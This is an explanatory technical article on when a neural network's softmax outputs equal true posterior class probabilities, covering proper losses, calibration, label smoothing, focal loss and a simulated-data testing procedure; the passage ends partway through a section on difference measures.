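# Whether softmax outputs are true posterior class probabilities, and how simulated data can test it

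## What it means for a softmax output to be a posterior

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural-network classifiers usually end with a softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. People commonly read these numbers as probabilities, taking an output of 0.69 for "chicken" to mean a 69% chance that the photograph shows a chicken. This treats the softmax output as a posterior, which is the probability of a class given the input.

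Softmax outputs are sometimes true posterior class probabilities. This is hard to check for a network trained on real photographs, because nobody knows the correct probabilities for a given photograph. In a simulation, the programmer chooses the probabilities that produce the data, so anyone can calculate the correct posterior and compare it with the network's output.

### From scores to probabilities

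The raw scores go by the name of logits. A network with K classes computes one logit z for each class, and a logit can be any real number. The softmax output for class k is

softmax(z)_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the example of an image with three candidate classes. The logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by the total gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The outputs depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to all three multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Chicken's logit exceeds cat's by 1.2, so chicken's output is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times cat's.

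So far this is only arithmetic on three scores. It involves no fact about how common chickens are or what they look like. Bayes' rule uses both kinds of fact. Suppose a generating process first picks a class and then produces an input from that class. The class prior p(k) is how frequent class k is before anyone sees the input. The class-conditional likelihood p(x|k) is how probable the input x is, given class k (for continuous inputs, a probability density). Bayes' rule combines them:

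p(k|x) = p(x|k) p(k) / [p(x|1) p(1) + … + p(x|K) p(K)]

The result is the true posterior for that process. Like the softmax, it divides one class's term by the sum of the terms for all classes. If each logit is log p(x|k) + log p(k), exponentiating it gives p(x|k) p(k), so the softmax of these logits is exactly the posterior. The blog post *Softmax, mixtures and exponential families* writes out this identity. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) applies it to attention, the step in which a transformer network weighs parts of its input against each other, and generalises it slightly by allowing the scores to include any constant shared by all the candidates.

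A softmax layer can output any list of positive numbers that sums to one, whether or not those numbers are posterior probabilities. For any such list q_1, …, q_K, setting z_k = log q_k makes the softmax return q_k. For example, a program with a softmax layer could report 98% chicken for every photograph.

The same blog post also reaches this point, starting from a remark that a softmax layer applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the class-conditional distributions belong to the exponential family, a broad group that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. This assumption excludes almost nothing, because any finite set of densities that are positive everywhere can count as such a family if one takes the log densities as the family's statistics. The softmax form therefore carries almost no information about the data.

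A classifier's accuracy also doesn't show whether its outputs are posterior probabilities. Dividing the three logits above by a positive number T, called the temperature, doesn't change the order of the classes. The output for chicken rises to 0.99 with T = 0.25 and falls to 0.42 with T = 4. A classifier that picks the top class makes the same decisions at T = 0.25, T = 1 (the original logits) and T = 4, so its accuracy is the same, but at most one of the three sets of outputs can be the posterior.

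The claim that needs support is therefore that the logits equal log prior plus log likelihood, up to a constant shared by all classes. Some proofs show that training pushes the logits toward those values, but their premises may not hold.

### Two Gaussian classes

*How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* (Xie, 2025) gives a small example in which every quantity is known. There are two classes, each with prior 1/2. If the process picks class 1, it draws a number x from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). If it picks class 2, it draws x from N(3,1).

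The equal priors cancel in Bayes' rule. Dividing top and bottom by p(x|1) leaves one ratio to work out, p(x|2)/p(x|1). The two densities have the same normalising constant, so the ratio is exp[−(x−3)²/2 + x²/2], which simplifies to exp(3x − 4.5). Hence

P(class 1|x) = 1 / [1 + exp(3x − 4.5)]

At x = 1 the density is 0.242 under class 1 and 0.054 under class 2, so the posterior probability of class 1 is 0.242/(0.242 + 0.054) = 0.82. It falls to 0.50 at x = 1.5, halfway between the means, and to 0.01 at x = 3.

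The exponent 3x − 4.5 is a straight line in x, even though each log density contains a square. Both log densities contain the same term, −x²/2, and the softmax ignores anything the classes share. The cancellation works in any number of dimensions. Let class k be Gaussian with mean vector μ_k, and let all classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the measurements spread and how they vary together. Every log density then contains −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x. Dropping that term leaves the logit

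z_k = μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k + log p(k)

which is a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant. A classifier with a single layer of weights can represent it exactly. Jordan and Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, derive the two-class version, and note that it extends to exponential-family densities generally, provided the classes differ only in location and have the same scale parameter.

When the classes have different standard deviations, the difference between the logits is no longer linear in x. In a second example, *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* gives class 1 mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and class 2 mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The x² terms no longer cancel, and the difference becomes 0.375x² − x − 0.19. Class 1 is more probable below about x = −0.18, and again above about x = 2.85 because the narrower density of class 2 falls off faster. Logits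 linear in x can cross only once, so a single-layer softmax classifier on x alone cannot output this posterior however much data it is trained on, but a network with hidden layers could.

### What "true" refers to

The true posterior at x = 1 is 0.82 for the process just described. If class 1 were rarer, or class 2 more spread out, the posterior at x = 1 would be different.

The true posterior also depends on what x reveals. Suppose the process produces x = 1, but an observer learns only that x fell below 1.5. A draw from class 1 does so 93.3% of the time and a draw from class 2 only 6.7% of the time, so this observer should put the probability of class 1 at 0.93. Someone who sees the exact value should say 0.82, and someone who watched the process pick the class should say 1 or 0. All three are correct given what they know. Similarly, a classifier that receives thumbnails and one that receives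 full-size photographs have different true posteriors to match, even when the scenes are identical.

Nobody wrote down the process that produced real photographs, so Xie treats the posterior reading of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as hypothetical. On this reading, the outputs approximate a posterior if someone can find a generative model that produced the data. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, takes the stronger view that no probability is a property of the event itself. Each one comes from a choice of which facts to take into account and a rule for turning them into a number. For example, the actress Angelina Jolie reported that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, a figure that presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently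 would have quoted another figure. Even the odds in roulette depend on which facts are used, since Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device in the 1960s that predicted the wheel better than equal odds do.

One can doubt that this holds for every probability (radioactive decay is the usual counterexample) and still accept it for classifiers, because people clearly choose the input. The dispute mostly doesn't arise in a simulation, because the programmer fixes both the process and the input.

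*Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes three concepts of probability: evidential support, a person's degree of confidence, and physical chance. For a class probability, the relevant contrast is between long-run frequency and degree of belief. As a frequency, 0.82 means that if someone runs the process many times and keeps only the draws very close to x = 1, about 82% of them will come from class 1. As a degree of belief, it means that a person who knows the process and sees x = 1, but not the class, should be 82% confident in class 1. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, note that terms such as "true probabilities" in machine learning often refer to the long-run frequency, while a Bayesian means how plausible a class is given the information at hand. The two numbers agree when that information includes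 the whole generating process, but they can differ when it is only a finite sample.

### Likelihoods, weights and predictive probabilities

The posterior is easy to confuse with the likelihood, partly because it is calculated from the likelihood. At x = 1 the two likelihoods are 0.242 and 0.054. They need not sum to one, since each comes from a different distribution over x. The difference between posterior and likelihood matters most for unusual inputs. At x = −10 the posterior for class 1 is 1 to about fifteen decimal places, yet the density of class 1 there is below 10⁻²². This input is very untypical of class 1, but it is even less typical of class 2, and the process generates only those two classes. A softmax output close to 1, even a perfectly correct one, is therefore no evidence that the input resembles anything in the class.

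In the neural-network literature, "posterior" can also mean a distribution over the network's weights given the training set. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes how to calculate it with Bayes' rule, by multiplying a prior over weights by the likelihood of the training data under those weights and dividing by a normalising constant. Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights rather than a distribution over them, but the network's softmax outputs can still match the class posterior.

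Averaging over that uncertainty gives the posterior predictive, a class probability that includes every model compatible with the training data, weighted by its plausibility given those data. Grefsrud and colleagues show the effect in the simplest case, with no input x. After a single observation of class 1, the observed frequency of class 1 is 100%, but someone who began by treating every underlying frequency as equally plausible would put the probability that the next item is class 1 at 2/3. With more data, the two estimates converge on the long-run frequency.

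A standard softmax output does not include this averaging. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, describe it as an estimate of the class probability under the generating process, without the uncertainty due to finite data. The methods they study put a distribution over the logits and average the resulting softmax outputs. Averaging the logits first would give a different answer. Suppose two two-class models are equally plausible, and the class 1 logit minus the class 2 logit is 0 in one model and 4 in the other. Their outputs for class 1 are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. Averaging the logits first gives a difference of 2 and an output of 0.88.

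The posterior predictive is arguably the better answer for someone who has the training data but does not know the process that generated it. It is still not the true posterior, and a network's output could be close to either one without being close to the other.

### Calibration

People most often confuse being a posterior with being calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the inputs to which it gives probability q, a fraction q have the outcome. For example, it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the condition for a yes-or-no outcome y and a predictor p as E[y | p(x) = v] = v, for every value v that p outputs.

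The true posterior is always calibrated, but so are many other predictors. For example, a data set might contain two equally large groups of inputs, where the true probability of class 1 is 1/4 in the first group and 3/4 in the second, and the group can be determined from the input. A classifier that gives class 1 a probability of 1/2 for every input is perfectly calibrated, because out of 100 inputs from each group, about 25 and 75 belong to class 1, or 100 out of 200 overall. Yet its prediction differs from the true posterior for every input.

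*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical version, in which a calibrated risk score of 0.6 covers one subgroup where everyone has cancer and another where 20% do. The paper also shows that calibration and the best possible accuracy together don't guarantee true posteriors. It constructs a classifier that has both, but whose probabilities differ from the true posterior everywhere. Each reported probability stays on the same side of the decision threshold as the true one, so the decisions are unaffected.

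*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) distinguishes the probability of the class given the input from its probability given only the classifier's score. A perfectly calibrated score equals the second probability. In the two-group example, 1/2 is therefore the correct posterior for someone who sees only the classifier's output, but not for someone who can also see which group the input belongs to. Gopalan and Hu show that a person deciding whether to take an umbrella based on the forecast alone can treat a calibrated forecast as if it were the true probability.

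A less informative forecast can even score better on measured calibration. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always reports the overall average of 1/2 scores better on expected calibration error, the most popular measure, than one who reports each event's true probability. The truthful forecaster hardly ever gives the same number twice, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, while the other forecaster's errors average out.

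## What the proofs show and what they assume

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The proofs show that, for the usual loss, the outputs that minimize the average loss are the true posterior probabilities of the process that produced the training data. The proofs are short and sound, but they rely on strong assumptions, most of which ordinary training violates to some degree.

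### Cross-entropy

The usual loss for a softmax classifier is cross-entropy. For an example x with label y, the loss is −log q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the softmax output for class y. With natural logarithms, an output of 0.9 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.11 nats, and an output of 0.1 gives 2.30 nats.

Take a single input x, and let p_k be the true posterior probability of class k and q_k the softmax output. The process gives this input label k with probability p_k, so the expected loss at x is −Σ p_k log q_k, summed over the classes. Adding and subtracting Σ p_k log p_k splits it into two parts:

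−Σ p_k log q_k = −Σ p_k log p_k + Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true posterior. It measures how unpredictable the label remains once x is known, and it does not depend on the network. The second term is the KL divergence, the extra expected loss from reporting q when the truth is p.

Gibbs' inequality states that the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p. It follows from the fact that log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q_k/p_k gives

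Σ p_k log(q_k/p_k) ≤ Σ p_k (q_k/p_k − 1) = Σ q_k − Σ p_k = 0

and the left-hand side is the KL divergence with its sign reversed. (Classes with p_k = 0 drop out of the sum and don't affect the conclusion.)

In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, the true probability of class 1 at x = 1 is 0.82, and the entropy there is 0.471 nats. A network that outputs 0.82 has an expected loss equal to this entropy. An output of 0.95 raises the loss to 0.581, and an output of 0.60 raises it to 0.584.

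Averaging over all the inputs that the process generates gives the central result:

expected loss = average entropy of p(y|x) + average KL divergence of q(y|x) from p(y|x)

The minimum is therefore at q(y|x) = p(y|x). *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* derives this specifically for softmax outputs, and *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) writes the loss in the same form.

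A network can learn probabilities from labels alone because the average of −log q(y|x) over labelled examples has the same expected value as the cross-entropy calculated directly from the true posteriors. Labels for similar inputs occur in the proportions given by those posteriors, and the averaging recovers those proportions.

The softmax matters because the loss on each example contains only the output for the correct class. If the outputs were free to take any value, a network could reduce its loss by raising all of them at once. Under a softmax, raising one output lowers the others. The derivative of the expected loss at x with respect to the logit z_k works out as q_k − p_k, so a small step of gradient descent on the logits lowers a logit whose class has too high an output and raises one whose class has too low an output. The derivatives are all zero only at the posterior. (If some p_k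 is exactly 0, the softmax can approach it but never reach it, because that would take an infinite gap between logits.)

### Squared error

Much of the early work on neural networks used squared error instead. Here each class has a target d_k, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and the loss is the sum of (q_k − d_k)² over the classes. At a given x, the target for class k is 1 with probability p_k, so the expected loss on that output is

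p_k(1 − q_k)² + (1 − p_k)q_k² = (q_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)

The last term is the variance of the target, which, like the entropy above, doesn't depend on the outputs. The remaining term is zero only at q_k = p_k. This argument treats each output separately, so it doesn't need a softmax. The outputs sum to one at the minimum because the posterior does. Adding a softmax doesn't change the minimum, since a softmax can produce the posterior or come arbitrarily close to it.

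Cross-entropy and squared error have the same minimum but weigh errors differently. If the true probability is 0.82, outputs of 0.95 and 0.60 add nearly the same amount of cross-entropy, but 0.60 adds almost three times as much squared error on that output as 0.95 does (0.048 against 0.017). This makes no difference to a network that reaches the posterior exactly, but it affects the probabilities an imperfect network learns.

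### From a 1973 textbook to a general rule

Richard Duda and Peter Hart published the squared-error result for two classes in their 1973 textbook on pattern classification. Between 1989 and 1991, as interest in neural networks revived, at least seven papers derived it again or extended it. In *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (1991), Richard and Lippmann brought this work together, gave short proofs for squared error and cross-entropy, and tested the result on small simulated problems. They thought their colleagues understood it poorly. People often took network outputs for likelihoods, or thought that an output far from both 0 and 1 meant the network needed more training, when the classes might simply overlap.

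Richard and Lippmann's proofs apply to unconstrained outputs. Their version of cross-entropy adds a term in log(1 − q_k) for every class that is not the label, which stops the outputs from all rising together. They also describe the softmax and the loss −log q(y|x), but give no proof for that combination. *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* provides one.

A natural further question is which other losses would do. With two classes, let q be the output for class 1, L₁(q) the loss when the label is class 1, and L₀(q) the loss when it is class 2. The expected loss is pL₁(q) + (1 − p)L₀(q). For its minimum to lie at q = p whatever p is, the derivatives must satisfy

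L₁′(q) = −[(1 − q)/q] L₀′(q)

Choosing one of the two functions therefore fixes the other, up to a constant. If L₀(q) is q², then L₁(q) must be (1 − q)², which is squared error. If L₀(q) is −log(1 − q), then L₁(q) must be −log q, which is cross-entropy. Hampshire and Pearlmutter found this condition for losses that treat the two labels symmetrically (*Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, 1990). Miller, Goodman and Smyth proved that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient for a more general class of losses, including those for targets anywhere between 0 and 1 (*On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, 1993).

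The same equation also helps with losses that fail the condition. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Any Reasonable Cost Function Can Be Used for a Posteriori Probability Approximation*, show that with two classes, the posterior at the minimum is

p = L₀′(q) / [L₀′(q) − L₁′(q)]

for any smooth loss that grows as the output moves away from the label. Anyone who knows the loss can therefore convert the output into a posterior without further data, provided the network has reached the minimum. They credit the idea to Dennis Lindley, who in 1982 applied it to a person, such as a physician, who states a degree of confidence and then receives a score. Their results for more than two classes are weaker, because they could not give general conditions under which such a conversion exists.

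### The list of premises

For a trained network's outputs to equal the posterior, five things must hold:

- the loss is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the reported probabilities equal the true ones
- the training data are unlimited
- the network is able to express the posterior
- training reaches the global minimum
- the training samples come from the process of interest

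Even then, the result covers only inputs that the process actually generates.

### Losses whose minimum is somewhere else

Miller and colleagues use the example of 100 patients with the same symptom, 90 of whom have a disease. A network trained on these records should output a disease probability of 0.90. If 0.90 is the true probability, the minima of several losses are as follows.

| Loss | Output at the minimum |
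|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 |
| Squared error | 0.90 |
| Absolute error | 1.00 |
| Fourth power of the error | 0.68 |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Focal loss with γ = 2 | 0.69 |

Absolute error pushes every probability above one half to 1, so 0.90 and 0.60 both become 1 and no later correction can separate them. Fourth-power error pulls outputs toward one half, turning 0.90 into 0.68, but the conversion formula of Saerens and colleagues recovers the 0.90. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) illustrates why the definition says "strictly". The 0–1 loss, which counts only wrong decisions, is proper because reporting the true probability achieves its minimum. It isn't strictly proper, because in this example any report above one half achieves the same minimum.

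Label smoothing is a common technique, usually used to reduce overfitting. It takes a small amount e from the target of 1 for the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. If the true probability of class k at input x is p_k, the average target is (1 − e)p_k + e/K, and cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals this average. With e = 0.1 and two classes, a true probability of 0.90 leads to an output of 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.86. With the same e and 1,000 classes, even a completely unambiguous photograph should get an output of only about 0.90. Hampshire and Pearlmutter derived the general form of this result, for targets other than 0 and 1, in 1990.

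According to Xia and colleagues, label smoothing is so standard for ImageNet classifiers that some papers use it without mentioning it. Someone who downloads such a classifier may therefore not know that it was trained to output something other than the posterior.

In principle, one can correct an output simply by subtracting e/K and dividing by 1 − e. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, point out that the corrected numbers can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With two classes and e = 0.1, an output of 0.99 becomes 1.04. This couldn't happen at the exact minimum of the loss, where no output would exceed 0.95.

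Smoothing also has effects that this formula does not predict. In a two-class problem, it would not change how inputs rank by certainty if training reached the exact minimum. But Xia and colleagues found that it made trained networks worse at identifying their likely mistakes. To keep the error rate among accepted images at or below 1%, their smoothed ImageNet models had to reject almost all images. Their explanation is that smoothing holds down the largest logit more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. If so, undoing the smoothing with a fixed formula will not recover the posterior from a real network.

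Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the output for the correct class. This reduces the influence of examples that the network already classifies confidently, which helps when one class is much more common than the others. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that the outputs that minimize the loss rank the classes correctly, so choosing the class with the highest output is optimal, but that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives the example of an input that occurs 100 times in the training set, 80 times with a positive label. With γ = 2, the output that minimizes the loss is a little over 0.62 rather than 0.8.

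If the loss on an example is ℓ(q), where q is the output for the correct class, and the outputs must sum to one, then p_k ℓ′(q_k) is the same for every class k at the minimum of the expected loss. Here p_k is the true posterior probability of class k. For cross-entropy, ℓ′(q) = −1/q, so p_k/q_k is constant and q must equal p. For focal loss, ℓ′ shrinks faster as q approaches 1, so the minimum is generally at a q that differs from p. The same condition gives the posterior from the outputs, since p_k is proportional to −1/ℓ′(q_k).

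With two classes, focal loss gives the likelier class too little probability unless the true probabilities are 0 and 1 or both one half. Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026) prove in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* that with many classes, the distribution that minimizes the loss equals the true distribution only if γ = 0 or the true distribution is uniform over the classes that can occur. Otherwise, high probabilities fall and intermediate ones rise. Very small probabilities can shrink further, which is a problem because people choose focal loss to help rare classes. This shrinkage never occurs with two classes, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that it doesn't occur with three.

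Charoenphakdee and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data with one measurement and three classes, where they could calculate the posterior. A network trained with cross-entropy matched it closely. Networks trained with focal loss (γ = 1 and γ = 5) predicted almost the same classes, but their confidence was too low. Dividing their logits by a fitted temperature still left a large gap from the posterior, while the exact conversion brought the KL divergence almost to zero.

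On real photographs, focal loss has nonetheless often produced better-calibrated classifiers than cross-entropy. Komisarenko and Kull explain this as two errors that cancel. Networks trained with cross-entropy tend to be overconfident on new data, and focal loss pushes them toward underconfidence. The results of Charoenphakdee and colleagues fit this account. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best γ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network. It rose to 3 when the 110-layer network was trained on a tenth of the data. The best setting should not depend so strongly on network size if focal loss were correcting something about the photographs.

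### Limited data, limited networks and incomplete training

With finite data, a network minimises its average loss over the training set, so the "true" probabilities in the proof become frequencies in that set, as Miller and colleagues state explicitly. In their medical example, 90 of the 100 patients had the disease. If the long-run rate is 90%, another 100 could easily have included 87 or 93 cases. The sampling error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points even in this favourable case, where many records share the same input.

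Photographs almost never repeat in a training set, so each one appears with a single label, and that label has a frequency of 100% for that photograph. The training loss is therefore lowest when the network gives every training label a probability of 1, which a large enough network can do by memorising the labels. The network pools information from similar inputs only if something restricts it or its training, and the proofs don't establish whether it will pool that information correctly.

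Miller and colleagues prove that when a network is too simple to express the posterior, minimizing a loss that meets their condition gives the closest approximation the network can express, as measured by that loss. For cross-entropy, this is the approximation with the smallest average KL divergence. It can still be badly wrong for particular inputs. In the earlier example with unequal standard deviations, the true probability of class 1 at x = 4 is 0.86, but the best single-layer classifier gives class 2 the higher probability there because class 2 has the higher mean.

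If each logit includes an adjustable constant, then at the minimum of the cross-entropy, each class's average output equals the frequency of that class, even when the model cannot represent the true posteriors. Richard and Lippmann recommend comparing these two numbers to check whether outputs are posteriors. A large difference indicates a problem, but a match is weak evidence, because a classifier that ignored its input and always reported the class frequencies would also pass.

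Simple problems need only small networks. Ito and Srinivasan (2001), in *Bayesian decision theory on three layered neural networks*, consider two classes and d measurements. If the log ratio of the two posteriors is linear in the measurements, two hidden units are enough to approximate the posterior as closely as one likes, on average over the inputs. If the log ratio is quadratic, as for Gaussian classes with different covariance matrices, d + 1 hidden units are enough. The unequal-width example has one measurement, so it needs no more than two hidden units.

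Training may fail to find the right weights even when a network has enough capacity. For a single-layer softmax classifier, cross-entropy is convex in the weights, so any local minimum is also a global one. Networks with hidden layers have no such general guarantee, and Ito and Srinivasan's result is conditional on training not getting stuck in a local minimum. Penalties on large weights also move the minimum, even when the loss itself is strictly proper.

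These premises can conflict when data are scarce. Hampshire and Pearlmutter observe that a network with ample capacity will then learn chance patterns in its sample, and that a smaller network often does better on new data, even though it cannot express the true posterior. Stopping training early can help for a similar reason. The proof relies on minimizing the expected loss over the whole data-generating process, and the minimum of the training loss may be far from that minimum.

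### Samples from a different process

A network that satisfies every other premise learns the posterior of the process that produced its training examples, including any mistakes in the labels. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives the result for two classes. If a fraction e₁ of the items in class 0 receive the label 1, and a fraction e₀ of the items in class 1 receive the label 0, the network learns

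(1 − e₀ − e₁) p(1|x) + e₁

as its probability for class 1. With 5% of labels wrong in each direction, a true 0.90 becomes 0.86. This is the same shift as label smoothing of 0.1 produces, because in expectation the two procedures change the targets in the same way. The difference is that 0.86 is the correct posterior for the recorded label in the noisy data. It is wrong only as a probability of the actual class.

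Choosing which examples to train on can have a similar effect. Richard and Lippmann warn against training more heavily on examples that the network often confuses, which was common practice at the time. The choice then depends on the labels as well as the inputs, so the proportions of labels at a given x no longer match those in the original process. Changing how common each class is, or weighting the classes in the loss, also changes the posterior that the network learns. Oversampling certain inputs without regard to their labels leaves p(y|x) the same and changes only how much weight training gives to errors at those inputs.

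### Inputs that rarely occur

The expected loss is an average over inputs, so an error at x counts in proportion to how often x occurs. If the process never generates an input, the model's output for that input does not affect the loss, so minimizing the loss does not determine that output.

The proof also puts almost no constraint on the network's outputs for rare inputs. With the two Gaussian classes N(0,1) and N(3,1), only about one draw in seven million exceeds 8, and the true posterior there is almost exactly 1 for class 2. A network that reported one half for every such input would raise its expected loss by about a ten-millionth of a nat, which is too little to detect in any realistic training run. A trained network might still get these inputs right, because the true log-odds in this example follow a straight line, and a line fitted to the common inputs would extend correctly to the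 rare ones. That would be due to the form of the network, since the proof gives no reason to expect it.

Likewise, if a photo classifier was never trained on drawings, X-rays or random noise, the proofs don't support reading its outputs for those inputs as posteriors.

### What a nearly minimal loss guarantees

No real network reaches the minimum exactly, so it is useful to know how far the outputs can be from the posterior when the loss is slightly too high. For cross-entropy, the excess over the minimum is precisely the average KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a bound on the probabilities. With two classes it reads

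|p − q| ≤ √(KL/2)

at each input. Averaging over inputs preserves the bound, because the square root is a concave function: the mean absolute error is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. An excess loss of 0.02 nats therefore guarantees a mean absolute error of at most √0.01, or 0.1. To guarantee 0.01, the excess must be as low as 0.0002 nats. With more than two classes, the same bound applies to half the sum of the absolute errors over the classes.

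The bound is nearly exact when the true probability is close to one half. Reporting 0.60 when the truth is 0.50 adds 0.0204 nats to the expected loss. The same error adds more when the true probability is closer to 0 or 1. For example, reporting 0.89 when the truth is 0.99 adds 0.081 nats. The actual errors of a classifier that is usually confident and right may therefore be well below the bound.

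However, a bound on the average allows large errors at individual inputs. Suppose a network is exactly right for 99% of inputs but outputs 0.995 for the remaining 1%, where the true probability is 0.50. Its average excess loss is only about 0.02 nats, and its mean absolute error is about 0.005.

No inequality is necessary for squared error, because the excess loss on an output is exactly the average of (q − p)². An excess of 0.01 means a root-mean-square error of 0.1. Squared error is much less sensitive than cross-entropy to mistakes about rare events, though. Reporting 0.00001 when the truth is 0.001 understates the risk a hundredfold and adds 0.0036 nats to the cross-entropy, but only about a millionth to the squared error.

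All of these guarantees concern the expected loss on new draws from the process that generates the data. A low training loss is not enough, because a model can bring it close to zero by memorising labels. The guarantees also require the expected loss to reach its minimum, which for cross-entropy is the average entropy of the true posterior. This entropy is usually unknown outside a simulation, which makes the guarantees hard to apply. On real photographs, a test loss of 0.30 nats could come from perfect posteriors on ambiguous images or from poor ones on clear images.

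## How to test the reading with simulated data

A real photograph comes with a label but not with the true probability of that label. If a network gives "chicken" 0.69 and the label is "chicken", the true probability could have been 0.69, 0.55 or 1. A simulation avoids this problem because Bayes' rule gives the true probability for every input.

Nakjai, Ponsawat and Katanyukul (2021), in *Latent Cognizance*, wanted to know which probabilities a softmax classifier converges to. They used simulated data because priors and likelihoods are very hard or impossible to obtain in practice. Knowing both, they could calculate two candidate posteriors for the same input and see which one the softmax output was closer to. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, go further and consider the "true distribution" behind a data set an ill-defined idea except in simulations.

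### How many labels the alternative needs

Real data doesn't come with true probabilities, so testers usually group inputs with similar predictions for a class and compare the average prediction with the fraction of inputs labeled as that class. Suppose a network outputs 0.50 for a group of inputs whose true probability is 0.55. With n labels, the observed fraction has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so the error of 0.05 equals two standard errors when n is 400. Even then, the observed gap will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Catching the error four times out of five takes about 800 labels. An error of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is 10,000. These counts are for a single group, so testing ten ranges of predictions takes ten times as many labels.

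If the true probability for an input is known to be 0.50 and the softmax output is 0.55, the output's error is 0.05. Measuring it takes only that one input and no labels beyond those used to train the network.

Collecting more labels also doesn't reveal errors that cancel within a group, as Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbabilityBench*, a set of simulated text tasks with exact class probabilities. The earlier classifier that reports 1/2 for every input would look perfect no matter how many labels a tester collected.

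The random sampling of labels also affects the overall loss. Ferrer and Ramos calculated the cross-entropy of exactly correct posteriors twice, once from sampled labels and once from the known probabilities. The two results differed by 5% with 2,000 samples and by 2% with 20,000. For a set of overconfident posteriors, the differences were 10% and 5%. The posteriors were the same in both calculations, so the differences came only from which labels were sampled.

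### The procedure

1. Fix the number of classes, the prior of each class and the likelihood of the inputs given each class.
2. Draw a class from the prior, then an input from that class's distribution. Repeat until there are enough examples.
3. Train the network on the inputs and labels only.
4. Draw fresh inputs and calculate the exact posterior for each with Bayes' rule.
5. Run the network on the same fresh inputs and compare its outputs with the posteriors, input by input.

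*Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators* (2021) describes this test as two paths that start from the same prior and likelihoods. One path uses Bayes' rule, and the other involves sampling data and training a network on it.

Step 1 is the restrictive one because the tester must be able to calculate the likelihoods as well as sample from them, which rules out most realistic simulators. A program that renders convincing pictures of chickens can produce unlimited labelled examples, but there is usually no way to calculate how probable a particular picture was. This is why many tests use Gaussians. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) calls known class probabilities essential for synthetic data in calibration research. It lists several older Gaussian benchmarks, including Leo Breiman's "threenorm" problem from 1998, in which one class is a mixture of Gaussians, and his "ringnorm"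 problem, in which the classes have different variances.

High-dimensional inputs need not make the posterior harder to calculate. *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators* starts from a two-dimensional Gaussian vector v and uses p(y|v) as the posterior for a higher-dimensional input x. The substitution is valid whenever x determines v and contains no further information about the class.

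The posterior in step 4 must be for exactly the input that the network receives. Nakjai and colleagues round their Gaussian draws down to whole numbers, so they calculate the probability that a draw falls in each unit square rather than the density at a point. A tester who adds noise to the inputs or crops them must also account for that when calculating the posterior.

Step 3 requires care because the same program contains the true probabilities. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) keeps them only in the test set, while the training and validation sets contain only inputs and 0–1 labels. Using the true probabilities to choose when to stop training would give the network information that is unavailable with real data.

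### Measures of the difference

Here p is the exact posterior and q is the softmax output. There are three common ways to summarise how they compare over many test inputs.

The mean squared error is the average of (q_k − p_k)². Its square root is easy to interpret as a typical error in probability. Papers differ on whether they sum the error over the classes, average it or use only one class. With two classes, the sum is twice the value for one class.

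The KL divergence at one input is Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k), and the tester averages it over the inputs.

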